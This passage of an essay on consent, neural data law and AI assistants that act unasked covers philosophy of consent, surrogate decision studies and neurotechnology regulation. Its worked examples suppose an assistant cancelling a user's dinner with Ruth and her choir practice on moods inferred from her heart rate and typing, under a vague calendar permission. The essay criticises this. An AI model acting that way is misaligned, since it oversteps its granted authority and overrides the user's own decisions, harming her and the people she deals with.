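Dougherty separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. On this view, acting on a person's real but unexpressed willingness is wrong, but much less wrong than acting against their will.

Renzo's own position lies between the two. For full consent, the person must have waived her claim, and whoever acts must be responding to signs of that decision. If she has waived it but the other person would have gone ahead anyway, as the son would have, her consent is "defective". She no longer has the claim, but he may still owe her an apology or an explanation.

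A useful test for a machine is therefore whether it would have acted differently if she had decided differently. A decoder that registered the decision itself could pass. An assistant that books the trattoria because she nearly always agrees would fail, even on a night when she was willing. A system with a brain sensor would also fail if the sensor's signal was too weak to outweigh the system's prior expectation that she would agree.

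### Thinking a command on purpose

Suppose a paralysed woman silently says "order the soup" to an implant that she knows is listening. She wants the implant to pick up her words and act on them, which is close to what Grice required of a speaker. Renzo denies that the permission reader's light is communication, because it shows a person's state of mind only in the way that sweating shows she is hot, but the people in that example are connected to the device whether they like it or not. People already treat an order typed into a website as consent, although one could equally doubt that a machine recognises the intention behind it.

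Dougherty responds to the philosopher Victor Tadros's example of a person who wrongly believes she is telepathic. If consent requires only an attempt to communicate, she can give it by thought alone. Dougherty distinguishes four views of what consent requires, and whether this person can consent by thought depends on which view is correct. The implant user makes the same attempt to communicate, but with equipment that works.

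| What consent requires | She silently addresses the order to the implant | She would be happy for it to order soup, but addresses nothing to it |
|---|---|---|
| A mental act | Consent | Consent, if she has waived her objection |
| An attempt to communicate | Consent | No consent |
| Public expression that gives sufficient evidence | Consent, if the decoded signal is clear enough to count | No consent |
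| An attempt that the recipient understands | Consent, once the order gets through correctly | No consent |

A deliberate silent command can therefore count as consent on all four views if the equipment is good enough. On three of them, it matters whether she addressed the thought to the device, and a keyword can help show that she did. If the decoder turns "soup" into "soap", she has not consented to the soap on any of the views.

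### Permission to read and permission to act

When people speak, the same words often reveal a wish and permit someone to act on it. A brain reader can reveal a wish without the person permitting anyone to act on it. The epilepsy patients in the Australian trial let a device read their brains, but it only gave warnings and left the response to them. By contrast, a tenant who sets up a monthly rent payment lets the bank act without letting it learn anything about her mood.

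A silent command can't authorise the first reading, because the device would have to read the user's brain to find out that she had allowed it to. This is a problem even on the view that consent is a mental state, because she might have consented but nobody else could know until after the reading. Permission to read therefore has to be given beforehand in some other way, such as through a conversation and a signature.

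Robertson, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, reviewed 51 articles that offered ethical guidance on devices that record or stimulate the brain. Some pointed out that brain recording bypasses the control people normally use to withhold information. A person being interviewed can refuse a question, but someone who agrees to a brain recording may not know what it reveals. Several raised the concern that people would agree to future uses of their brain data the way they accept long online terms and conditions. Only 17 of the articles discussed informed consent, and none reported involving people with lived experience of the conditions or devices.

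The two permissions also differ in how easily a person can take them back. She can tell an assistant to stop booking restaurants from today. She may be able to switch an implant off too, but Richter notes that the surgery is not easily reversible, and recordings that have already trained a decoder may be hard to remove from it.

### Permission by conduct

People often give permission without words, for instance by nodding or holding a door open. This is called implied consent, and it depends on both sides understanding what the action means. A user who taps a suggested booking has plainly agreed to it, but one who looks at it for four seconds may only be reading.

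Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* quotes Yale University's policy on sexual activity, under which nobody may infer consent from the absence of a "no". The stakes are far lower in most things an assistant does, but silence is ambiguous there too, particularly if the user never saw the question.

Silence can sometimes be meaningful, though. Dougherty allows that someone can show she has abandoned a scarf by leaving it unclaimed long after she could reasonably have been expected to claim it. An assistant could similarly message its user that it will move her haircut at six unless she objects. Her silence might count as agreement if she had read the message, could object easily and stood to lose little. Objecting isn't easy for someone who spells with her eyes, so her silence would show much less.

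### Permission in advance

Standing consent seems to be the natural basis for an assistant that acts without being asked, but it has limits. In *Promises and Consent*, Heir (2025) notes that people can arguably consent to some acts in advance, while others, such as sex, require consent at the time.

The requirement that consent be informed is the hardest to meet. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right, and examines what a person must understand to give it. A user has to know what she is authorising, but she can't foresee what a system will later infer about her, and its designers often can't either.

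The user can foresee what the assistant will do, however, so a standing permission can specify acts instead of inferences. "Handle my calendar" covers almost anything, while "Move work meetings that clash, but tell me the same day" covers a narrow range of acts whatever the assistant infers. For riskier acts, she could also restrict the evidence, for example by letting the assistant use her messages but not her heart rate. Restricting the evidence matters because an act can reveal the inference behind it. If an assistant declines every invitation from one colleague, the colleague may learn something that the user had never told anyone.

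Her permission should become more specific as the possible harm grows. A vague permission is enough for sorting photographs, since she can undo the result. Before an assistant spends her savings or writes to her sister, she should have specifically approved that kind of act, and perhaps set a spending limit. A reminder every few months would also help, because people forget settings they chose when they bought a phone.

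She must be able to withdraw the permission, and the two theories again disagree about when it ends. On the mental-state view, it ends when she changes her mind, even if the assistant can't tell. If ending it requires communication, she might be stuck with a permission she no longer wants until she manages to say so. A cautious designer can protect her under both theories by having the assistant pause at weak signs of reluctance and act only on clear signs of willingness. If it pauses unnecessarily, she only has to answer a question, which is better than having it do something she didn't want.

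### What she would have said

When a user has given no permission of any kind, a designer might argue that the user would have agreed if asked. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) considers two objections to giving this hypothetical consent any moral weight.

One objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that it isn't consent. Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it, and a person who would have consented hasn't used it. The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, and that wish already seems to justify giving it.

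Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that a doctor may not need to know the patient's reasons. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, love of her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, the fact they share, that she would have consented, can help justify it.

The answer to the first objection depends on why consent matters. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is terrified of needles and sees the fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist who would have refused because of a faith central to her life. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, even if permissible, because it attacks something she identifies with.

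Enoch calls this concern non-alienation, meaning that a person's life should fit her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can help meet it. Autonomy also involves sovereignty, or having the last say. Enoch's example is a daughter who won't pass the salt because she worries about her parent's health. No deep commitment is at stake, but the parent has asked for the salt and the decision belongs to the parent, regardless of what the parent would have decided under other conditions.

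This weakens the designer's argument, which works best for people who can't make a decision, because an assistant can usually ask its user what she wants. Enoch also mentions a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone taking it without asking. An assistant that took the book because it correctly predicted he would say yes would still have treated him badly.

What a person would say can also differ from what she stands by. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who, if conscious, would lose her nerve and accept the transfusion, and is unsure whether that answer or her religious commitment should count. An assistant faces the same choice with the smoker who would say yes to a cigarette this afternoon.

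### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Hospitals have the longest experience of acting on wishes that a person can't express. When a patient loses the ability to decide and has left no clear instructions, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well this works by asking patients who can still answer what they would choose if they had a particular illness, and asking their relatives to predict the answers.

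In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate, and neither were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

In a trial published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether advance directives, documents stating a patient's wishes about future treatment, help surrogates predict those wishes. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate. Some patients filled in a directive, and some also discussed it with their surrogate. Neither step made the surrogates' predictions more accurate, although discussion left some pairs more confident that the surrogate understood. Related work by the same group found that surrogates'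 predictions tended to resemble what they would want for themselves.

In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that they could predict elderly patients' choices by assuming that each wanted what most patients wanted, and that this was about as accurate as asking the patients' own surrogates. Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a more refined "patient preference predictor", which would use facts such as a patient's age and religion to estimate what similar people choose.

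In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model adapted to the patient's own writing and past decisions. It could in principle detect how a patient differs from others of her age and background, but it would need far more private information. They argued that such a system was feasible and desirable but did not measure its accuracy, so their paper gives no evidence that using personal data would be more accurate than a simple majority rule.

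A fair comparison would have to consider more than the overall score. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would want a treatment and 20 would refuse it. A rule that treats everyone is right for 80 patients. A personalised predictor might be right about 76 of those who want treatment and eight of those who would refuse it, or 84 in total. The score improves by only four points, but eight people would avoid a treatment they didn't want, and four would miss one they wanted.

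Philosophers disagree about whether greater accuracy is enough. Defenders of statistical predictors argue that the aim is to give patients what they would have chosen, so the more accurate method is the more respectful one. Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that a statistical predictor relies on something like "naked" statistical evidence, which many people would reject as grounds for a conviction in court. On this view, the fact that most people like a patient would refuse a ventilator has no proper connection to the patient's own views.

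Renzo makes a related point with a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver. A hurricane threatens a man's porch while he is abroad, and his neighbour Katya infers that he would want her to enter his property and reinforce the porch. She may well be right to do so. But she would infer the same thing if he had decided on a whim to keep everyone out. She therefore isn't responding to his decision, so Renzo doesn't think the man has consented. Renzo would say the same of a method that was more accurate in the long run, because he thinks we should respect autonomy in each individual case.

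This objection is much weaker for an unconscious patient, because she has made no decision that a better method could track and her relatives are also guessing. The objection is strongest for an assistant whose user is awake.

The answer also depends on what consent is for. *It's Good to be Autonomous* (2011) contrasts John Stuart Mill's view, that consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, with Joel Feinberg's, that each person is sovereign over her own life. A machine that judged a person's interests better than she did would weaken the case for asking her on Mill's view, but not on Feinberg's. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* adds that consent isn't only a means of control, since how people secure control over their lives affects their relationships. For example, a friend who always guesses correctly may order her the same drink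 as a friend who asks, but without giving her the chance to answer.

### What patients and the public want

Many patients care more about who decides than about whether the decision matches their stated wishes. In a study published in 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues asked two groups of seriously ill or elderly hospital patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide, doctors should follow their stated preferences about resuscitation or let their family and physician decide. In one group, 363 of 513 patients (71%) chose to let their family and physician decide, as did 504 of 646 (78%) in the other.

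Patients also disagree about how much freedom to give the people who decide for them. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway their surrogates and doctors should have to override an advance directive if that seemed best for the patient. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 31% would give complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. Even with a perfectly accurate prediction of the treatment a patient would want, surrogates and doctors would still need to know how much leeway that patient would give them.

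In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, most of the 1,169 outpatients who responded favoured using a preference predictor to help with decisions if they became incapacitated. They were considering a time when they couldn't answer for themselves, so their support is weak evidence that they would want an assistant to act on a prediction when it could ask them.

People are warier of devices in healthy brains. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chip implants that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Fifty-six percent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, and 13% said it would be a good idea. About six in ten said the implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. The survey question was about faster thinking, not about a company reading people's wishes. In 2023,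 Emiram Kablo and Patricia Arias-Cabarcos studied a more closely related subject, the attitudes of 287 people to brain data. Participants were interested in the technology, but privacy was critical to whether they would accept it, and the results pointed to the importance of consent and openness about who receives the data.

In 2020, Christian Meurisch and colleagues sent questions about assistants that act unasked to 272 people's phones during their daily lives, and collected 3,168 answers. How much initiative people wanted from an assistant varied with the person and the situation, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for public support.

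Even a large majority couldn't give permission for everyone else. As Renzo points out, people can release others only from duties owed to themselves, unless someone has delegated that power to them. If 90% of users say they would like an assistant to reorder their medicine, the other 10% have not agreed, and even the 90% have only given their opinion of the idea. Surveys can help a company decide which settings to offer and when to ask for permission.

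### The dinner she dreads

On Monday a woman accepts an invitation to dinner on Friday with Ruth, her former manager. By Friday afternoon she dreads it. She has complained to a friend, and her watch has recorded a racing heart each time she opened the restaurant's page. Her AI assistant, which has standing permission to "manage my calendar", correctly infers that she would love to stay at home and tells Ruth that she can't come.

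Whether she consented depends on what else she was thinking. In one version, she has decided to go anyway because Ruth helped her through a bad year. In the other, she has silently decided that she would be happy for the assistant to cancel.

| Basis for consent | She dreads it but has decided to go | She has silently decided to let the assistant cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's mental state | No, since dread doesn't waive her objection | Yes |
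| Dougherty's public behaviour | No | No, though cancelling is less wrong than in the other version |
| Renzo's combined view | No | Fully, if the assistant responded to signs of that decision. Otherwise the consent is defective |
| Implied consent | No, since people often complain about dinners they mean to attend | No, unless her conduct showed the decision |
| Standing consent | Doubtful, since managing a calendar needn't include speaking for her to a friend | Equally doubtful |
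| Hypothetical consent, on Enoch's account | No, since she would have refused | She would have agreed, but the decision was hers and she was there to make it |

A better calendar permission would help here, as would a message at four o'clock asking whether she wanted to cancel. As with the smoker's craving, a more accurate sensor would not help, because a decision about the assistant's role separates the two versions. By the threshold for acting discussed earlier, the message is worth sending, since it takes her a few seconds to answer and an unwanted cancellation could hurt a friendship.

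Suppose she had meant to go but feels relieved when she finds out. A designer might count this as a success. Renzo holds that people can't consent to something that has already happened, because nobody could respect their decision at the time of the act, though some philosophers defend retroactive consent. Her relief may be a good reason to forgive the assistant's maker, but it doesn't show that she would want the same thing next month, which the assistant could ask her directly.

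Ruth has a stake in this too. If accepting the invitation was a promise, only Ruth can release the woman from it. The woman can permit her assistant to write the message, but her permission doesn't settle whether she ought to cancel. In the version where she meant to go, the assistant has made her break a promise she intended to keep.

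## Laws, audits and safeguards for inferred thoughts

The woman's assistant cancelled her dinner with Ruth based on a conclusion it drew from her heartbeat, a complaint to a friend and a restaurant's web page. Most of the new laws on neural data would not limit what the assistant's maker may do with the record of her racing heart, because they protect only recordings of the nervous system.

### What 30 companies promised

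Even companies that do record brain activity promise their users little. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined 30 companies whose devices anyone could buy online. They did this for the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns to protect brain data. They compared each company's privacy policy and user agreements with international data protection standards, and wrote to the company through its own contact channel.

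| What Genser and colleagues looked for | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A public privacy policy that applies to the device | 22 |
| Explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| A reply to their message | 11 |
| A right to withdraw consent | 16 |
| A right to delete data | 14 |
| Both of these rights | 12 |
| Any mention of encryption | 6 |
| A promise to tell customers about a security breach | 5 |

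The audit's main finding was that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. It also concluded that 29 could pass data to third parties, but that figure includes nine companies whose policies were unclear. Two companies implied that they sold data, four said that they did not, and 24 did not mention selling it. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) reports that two companies had already sold brain data, which the audit did not establish.

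Treating an unclear policy as a risk is reasonable, since the company has made no clear commitment that it could be held to. But Genser and colleagues studied only documents. A company might keep every recording on the headset despite a poor policy, or ignore an excellent one. To find out what companies do with recordings, an auditor would have to use the devices and monitor what they transmit.

The audit's sample was also small. The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* counts 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, so the audit may have covered about a fifth of them. No one seems to have repeated it since. The European Brain Council has designed a voluntary seal for responsible companies, but the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes only a pilot to test the criteria with a few selected organisations.

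### Chile and the Emotiv ruling

Chile was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. An amendment of October 2021 requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. That wording is broad enough to include a conclusion about someone's mood, if it was drawn from a brain recording.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found he could not export his recordings without a paid licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details from the data it used for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research use required his specific consent, even if the data were anonymous. It also told the health and customs authorities to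 examine the device.

The ruling in Girardi's case against Emotiv shows that a user can win even when the company relies on its terms and conditions. However, Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties, and this one concerned stored recordings, not a headset acting on the user's behalf.

### American laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices with neural data. But the FTC has to judge these practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. The federal health privacy law covers brain data from medical care, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) points out that most consumer devices collect data outside that setting.

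In September 2025, three senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, which Congress has not passed. It would have the FTC study how neural data should be governed and recommend rules. The study would cover brain recordings as well as heart rate, eye movements, voice and other data that companies can use to infer a mental state. The bill would not by itself stop anyone from selling inferences about a user's mood.

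States have moved faster, passing five laws in two years by Pluribus News's count. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the texts of the first four, which differ a good deal.

| State | In force since | Measurements covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data that a company uses, or means to use, to identify someone |
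| California | January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information. Stricter rules apply only if the company infers characteristics |
| Montana | October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, and binds only organisations that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Leaves out the nerves in the rest of the body |

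Some of these limits look accidental. Montana's legislators added neurotechnology to a genetic privacy law without changing its definition of who must comply, so the law may not apply to a headset company that doesn't handle DNA. Colorado's limit may exclude nearly all neural data, since Victory notes that companies do not currently use it to identify people.

Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), which the governor signed in May, recognises six rights, including mental privacy, freedom of thought and the right to change one's mind about a neurotechnology. It does not define its terms or set any penalty, and an advisory council has until January 2027 to propose definitions. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) had listed the bill among those that would let individuals sue, but the signed text does not include that right.

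### European rules and international recommendations

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no special category for neural data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that this can include opinions and assessments. A company's guess that a user is sad is therefore the user's personal data, even if the guess is wrong, and the user can normally ask to see it. Health data have stronger protection, and in 2024 the same court decided that they include online orders for pharmacy-only medicines because of what the orders suggest about the customer's health.

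The EU's AI Act regulates some of what a company might do with such a guess. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that steers someone towards a particular restaurant seems unlikely to fall under this ban, even if it did so every Friday for a year.

The AI Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but only from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as her face, voice or heartbeat. Elsewhere, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so they are subject to requirements that include record-keeping and human oversight.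 In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027.

International bodies have issued recommendations that no court can enforce directly. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted one on responsible innovation in neurotechnology that calls for safeguarding personal brain data. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, two OECD groups followed it in October 2026 with a paper on governing such data. One group was made up largely of privacy officials and the other of neurotechnology experts.

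UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). The recommendation also addresses non-neural data used to infer mental states. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the recommendation imposes no enforceable bans and that its value lies in giving countries a common basis for reforming their own laws.

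### One low mood from three sources

In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, and Nita Farahany worry that laws on neural data focus on raw recordings and neglect what companies can infer by combining them with other data. Under such laws, a company could still sell a conclusion about someone's mental health or politics.

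Suppose three companies each infer that the same woman is in a low mood. One sells the EEG headband she wears. Another makes her phone's keyboard and has noticed that she is typing slowly, with long pauses. The third is an online shop where she has bought ice cream, a blanket and a book about grief.

| Law | Headband | Typing rhythm | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment | Covers the recording and the conclusion | Does not apply | Does not apply |
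| California's neural data law | Applies, because the company infers a characteristic | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| Colorado's neural data law | Applies only if the company uses the data to identify her | Same limit | Does not apply |
| Montana's law | Applies if the company also handles genetic data | Excludes it as motor activity | Does not apply |
| Connecticut's neural data law | Applies | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
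| GDPR | Applies, with stricter rules if the conclusion concerns her health | Same | Same |
| AI Act's emotion rules | Apply | Apply | Do not apply |

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat how a person types as biometric data, but not what she writes. A program that infers sadness from her pauses while typing therefore counts as emotion recognition, while one that infers it from the sentence "I've been crying all day" does not, although the sentence is much better evidence.

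Ienca and Farahany are right about the American neural data laws, but other laws cover some of what those laws miss. California's general privacy law counts a profile of someone's psychological trends as personal information, whatever its source. Colorado's rules usually require consent for inferences about a mental health condition, so much depends on whether a shopper's low mood on a single day counts as one. A shop could try to avoid the question by recording "responds to comfort offers" instead of "sad", and still show her the same advertisements.

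Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some state proposals count information derived from behaviour as neural data, while others exclude it. A definition that is too broad would cover every keyboard, since typing depends on nerves. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that neural data laws are necessary but that no definition of neural data can protect the privacy of the mind, because so much other data reveals what is in it. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) favours rules based on use, partly because they would leave basic researchers free to share recordings. In the example, a rule against selling conclusions about people's moods would bind all three companies equally.

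### Freedom of thought

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but they may not restrict freedom of thought itself, even in an emergency. Because that right has no exceptions, the definition of a violation matters a great deal.

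Few people dispute that a government violates the right to freedom of thought if it punishes someone for a thought or alters their thoughts through coercion. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, also counted the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts as part of the right. If he is correct, a machine that infers a thought without permission might violate the right even if nobody acts on the result.

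The objection to an absolute ban on inferring thoughts is that people infer one another's thoughts constantly. Criminal courts have to, because a murder conviction usually requires proof of what the defendant intended, and a ban would make such trials impossible. The argument for a ban is that a woman who knows a device can pick up her inner speech may start to censor it, and would then be less free to think even if she were never punished.

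One solution is to distinguish the method of inferring a thought from the inference itself, as *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* recommends. Forcing someone to wear a decoder could violate freedom of thought, whereas drawing conclusions from their conduct would fall under the right to privacy, which governments can limit for good reasons. Farahany's book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) similarly treats mental privacy as a right that can be limited and freedom of thought as narrow but absolute.

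This seems the most workable position, but its drawback is that only the headband could come under the absolute right, even though data from the headband and the keyboard led to the same conclusion about the woman's mood. The best defence of this difference is that she can choose what to type but can't stop her brain from producing signals. That defence is weaker if her job requires her to type all day.

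Some Indian police forces play statements about a crime to suspects wearing EEG headsets and look for signs that the suspects experienced the events, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that compelling someone to take a related test violated the protection against self-incrimination. Tests remain legal with consent, and some suspects ask for one to clear their names.

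In a report dated August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states ban all compulsory use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including decoders that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". His recommendations do not bind governments. Such decoders may not do what they claim. The decoding experiments showed that a language model can turn a poor recording into a believable sentence, so a court could punish a suspect for a thought she never had. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) adds that prosecutors might one day use recordings from gaming or wellness headsets.

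Some scholars have proposed new human rights for the mind, or "neurorights". *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* suggests that this debate is nearly over, and notes that even the Neurorights Foundation has removed the call for new rights from its website. Existing rights probably cover the worst cases. They are less useful against a company that guesses a customer is sad, because human rights treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws to restrain companies.

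### Consent, loyalty and whole systems

Most of the state laws rely on consent. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's as the most extensive, since it requires separate express consent for collecting data, using it in marketing or research, and disclosing it. The main objection is that consent rules leave people to protect themselves. Levin (2023) blames technology companies for teaching people to see privacy as an individual responsibility, and argues that the law has reinforced this mistake. Stanford Law School adds that people may not understand or control what a system infers about them. Of the 30 companies in the audit, 17 had no policy that mentioned neural data, so their customers could hardly have given informed consent to its use.

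Delaware has passed a law that depends less on consent. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that companies may not sell sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested. This rule works well for a company that sells headphones, but a company whose product anticipates customers' wishes could argue that it needs almost all their data.

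In 2025, Farahany and colleagues proposed a fiduciary duty that would require developers of brain-computer interfaces to act in their users' best interests, as lawyers and doctors must. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Farahany said that she now worries less about data leaving the device than about "what happens on the device". The duty would apply there too, so a developer whose assistant favored restaurants that paid commission would breach it even if every recording stayed private.

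Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, in response to similar proposals for social media companies. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a business that profits from influencing its users can't easily be loyal to both groups. A company could also use "best interests" as an excuse to overrule people, for example by hiding the cigarette shop from the smoker. Lawyers' professional rules partly address that problem by requiring them to follow a client's decisions about her goals, and a duty for developers would need the same condition.

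The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, wants regulators to look beyond individual devices. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concerns whole "infrastructures", which include the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that turn brain data into products. Such systems can infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user and influence her in a continuous loop, so a regulator who examined only the device would miss the loop's effect.

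ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the Group's five recommendations. They include stronger protection for inferences drawn from brain data, public bodies with the capacity to oversee these systems, and a review of whether current EU rules fit them. A plan this broad may give nobody a definite duty. Robertson and colleagues found a similar complaint from critics that existing ethical frameworks are too vague to apply. The Group also concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, so regulators could spend years preparing for products that never work.

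The fiduciary duty looks like the most useful of these ideas for an assistant that acts without being asked, because it governs what the assistant does as well as what its maker collects. It would still need rules on selling inferences, and the Group's recommendation on inferences would help with those.

### Controls for a system that acts

Suppose the keyboard company also runs an assistant, which cancels the woman's choir practice in response to her low mood. Several controls could have prevented this or limited the damage.

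She needs an off switch that she controls and that works at once. Sensing and acting should have separate switches, because she may be happy for a device to track her mood but not to write to the choir. For someone who is paralysed, the switch has to work without hands. The keyword lock tested in implant users is one option, though a person in distress may struggle to produce the right word. A carer or a timer could provide another way to turn the device off.

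The assistant should also ask for confirmation in proportion to the possible harm, as Horvitz's rule implies. It could dim the lights without asking, but should ask before it contacts anyone. Asking about everything would be a mistake, because the user may start approving requests without reading them. Suppose the assistant proposes 40 acts a day, two of them unwanted. She would stop both if she read every request, but if she approved three-quarters of the requests unread, an average of one and a half unwanted acts a day would go ahead with her recorded approval.

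A log should record which signal led to which act. For the choir practice, it might contain the following.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | Slow typing between 5:10 and 5:50 pm |
| Conclusion | Low mood, 43% likely, up from 20% before the signal |
| Threshold for acting | 40%, set by the company |
| Permission | "Manage my calendar", given in March |
| Act | Message to the choir leader at 5:52 pm |

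The 43% follows from Bayes' rule if she is low on 20 evenings in 100 and types slowly on 60% of those evenings and 20% of the others. She would then type slowly on 12 evenings when she is low and 16 when she is not. The log is therefore evidence that the company let the assistant act on a conclusion that was more likely wrong than right. The inference also skipped a step, because nothing in the log suggests that she misses choir when she is low, and she may go because it cheers her up.

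A log may not record the real cause of a decision, because the reason a language model gives can differ from what produced the act. An investigator could test the stated reason by running the decision again without the typing data. If the assistant still cancels, the slow typing was not the cause. A log of inferred moods is also a sensitive record that a court, an employer or a thief might want. It should stay on her device and be deleted after a fixed time.

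The assistant can easily undo a change to a calendar, but it can't take back a message that someone has read. A short delay can help. For instance, the assistant could hold the message for ten minutes while it shows her a notice. She should also be able to undo the inference that led to the act, because otherwise the assistant may cancel choir again next week.

Processing her signals on her phone or implant, instead of on the company's servers, would make them harder to sell or steal, but the assistant could still cancel choir. A small device may also be unable to run the most accurate models, so the assistant's guesses might be worse.

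### Who answers for an unwanted act

As far as the choir leader knows, the woman cancelled. Contract law often likewise treats an assistant's actions as its user's. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If her assistant had bought a non-refundable concert ticket, she would probably owe the money and have to recover it from the assistant's maker, whose terms of service may well exclude such claims.

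In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The woman is not a business deploying AI to its customers, but she did deploy the assistant, at least on paper, so the same principle could count against her.

European law will soon make some claims against developers easier. A new directive on defective products applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for her to prove one. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. It would help someone hurt by a robotic arm, but not a woman who missed choir or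 whose friends learned that she was depressed. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

Responsibility should broadly follow control. The company chose the 40% threshold and decided that a low mood was a reason to cancel, so it should be responsible for both choices. The woman should be responsible for an act she specifically approved after a clear question. A vague permission such as "manage my calendar" should shift little responsibility to her, because the company wrote the setting and knew much more than she did about what the assistant might infer.

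All this is harder to enforce when she gave no instruction. If she had typed "cancel choir on Thursday" and the assistant had cancelled Tuesday's practice, anyone could compare the message with the act and see the error. Without an instruction, they can compare the act only with what she wanted at 5:52 pm, and there is no reliable record of that. She might misremember it, or deny it because she regrets the ticket. The company has a financial interest in insisting that its guess was right, and it can point to the slow typing as evidence.

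An auditor could measure how often an AI assistant wrongly guesses what users want. The company would randomly pick one in 20 of the actions its assistant was about to take, and ask the user whether to go ahead with each one. If users refused 300 of 1,000 such actions, then about 30% of the actions taken without asking were probably unwanted too, give or take three percentage points. Asking might influence some answers, but less than it would after the assistant had already acted, such as by sending a message.

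A regulator could use that to judge whether the assistant was fit for sale, but not whether this woman wanted to sing on this Tuesday. In a single case, it would be better to compare the act with the permission written beforehand, and to make the company prove that the permission covered the act. If the permission did not cover it, the company should be held responsible even if it guessed her mood correctly.
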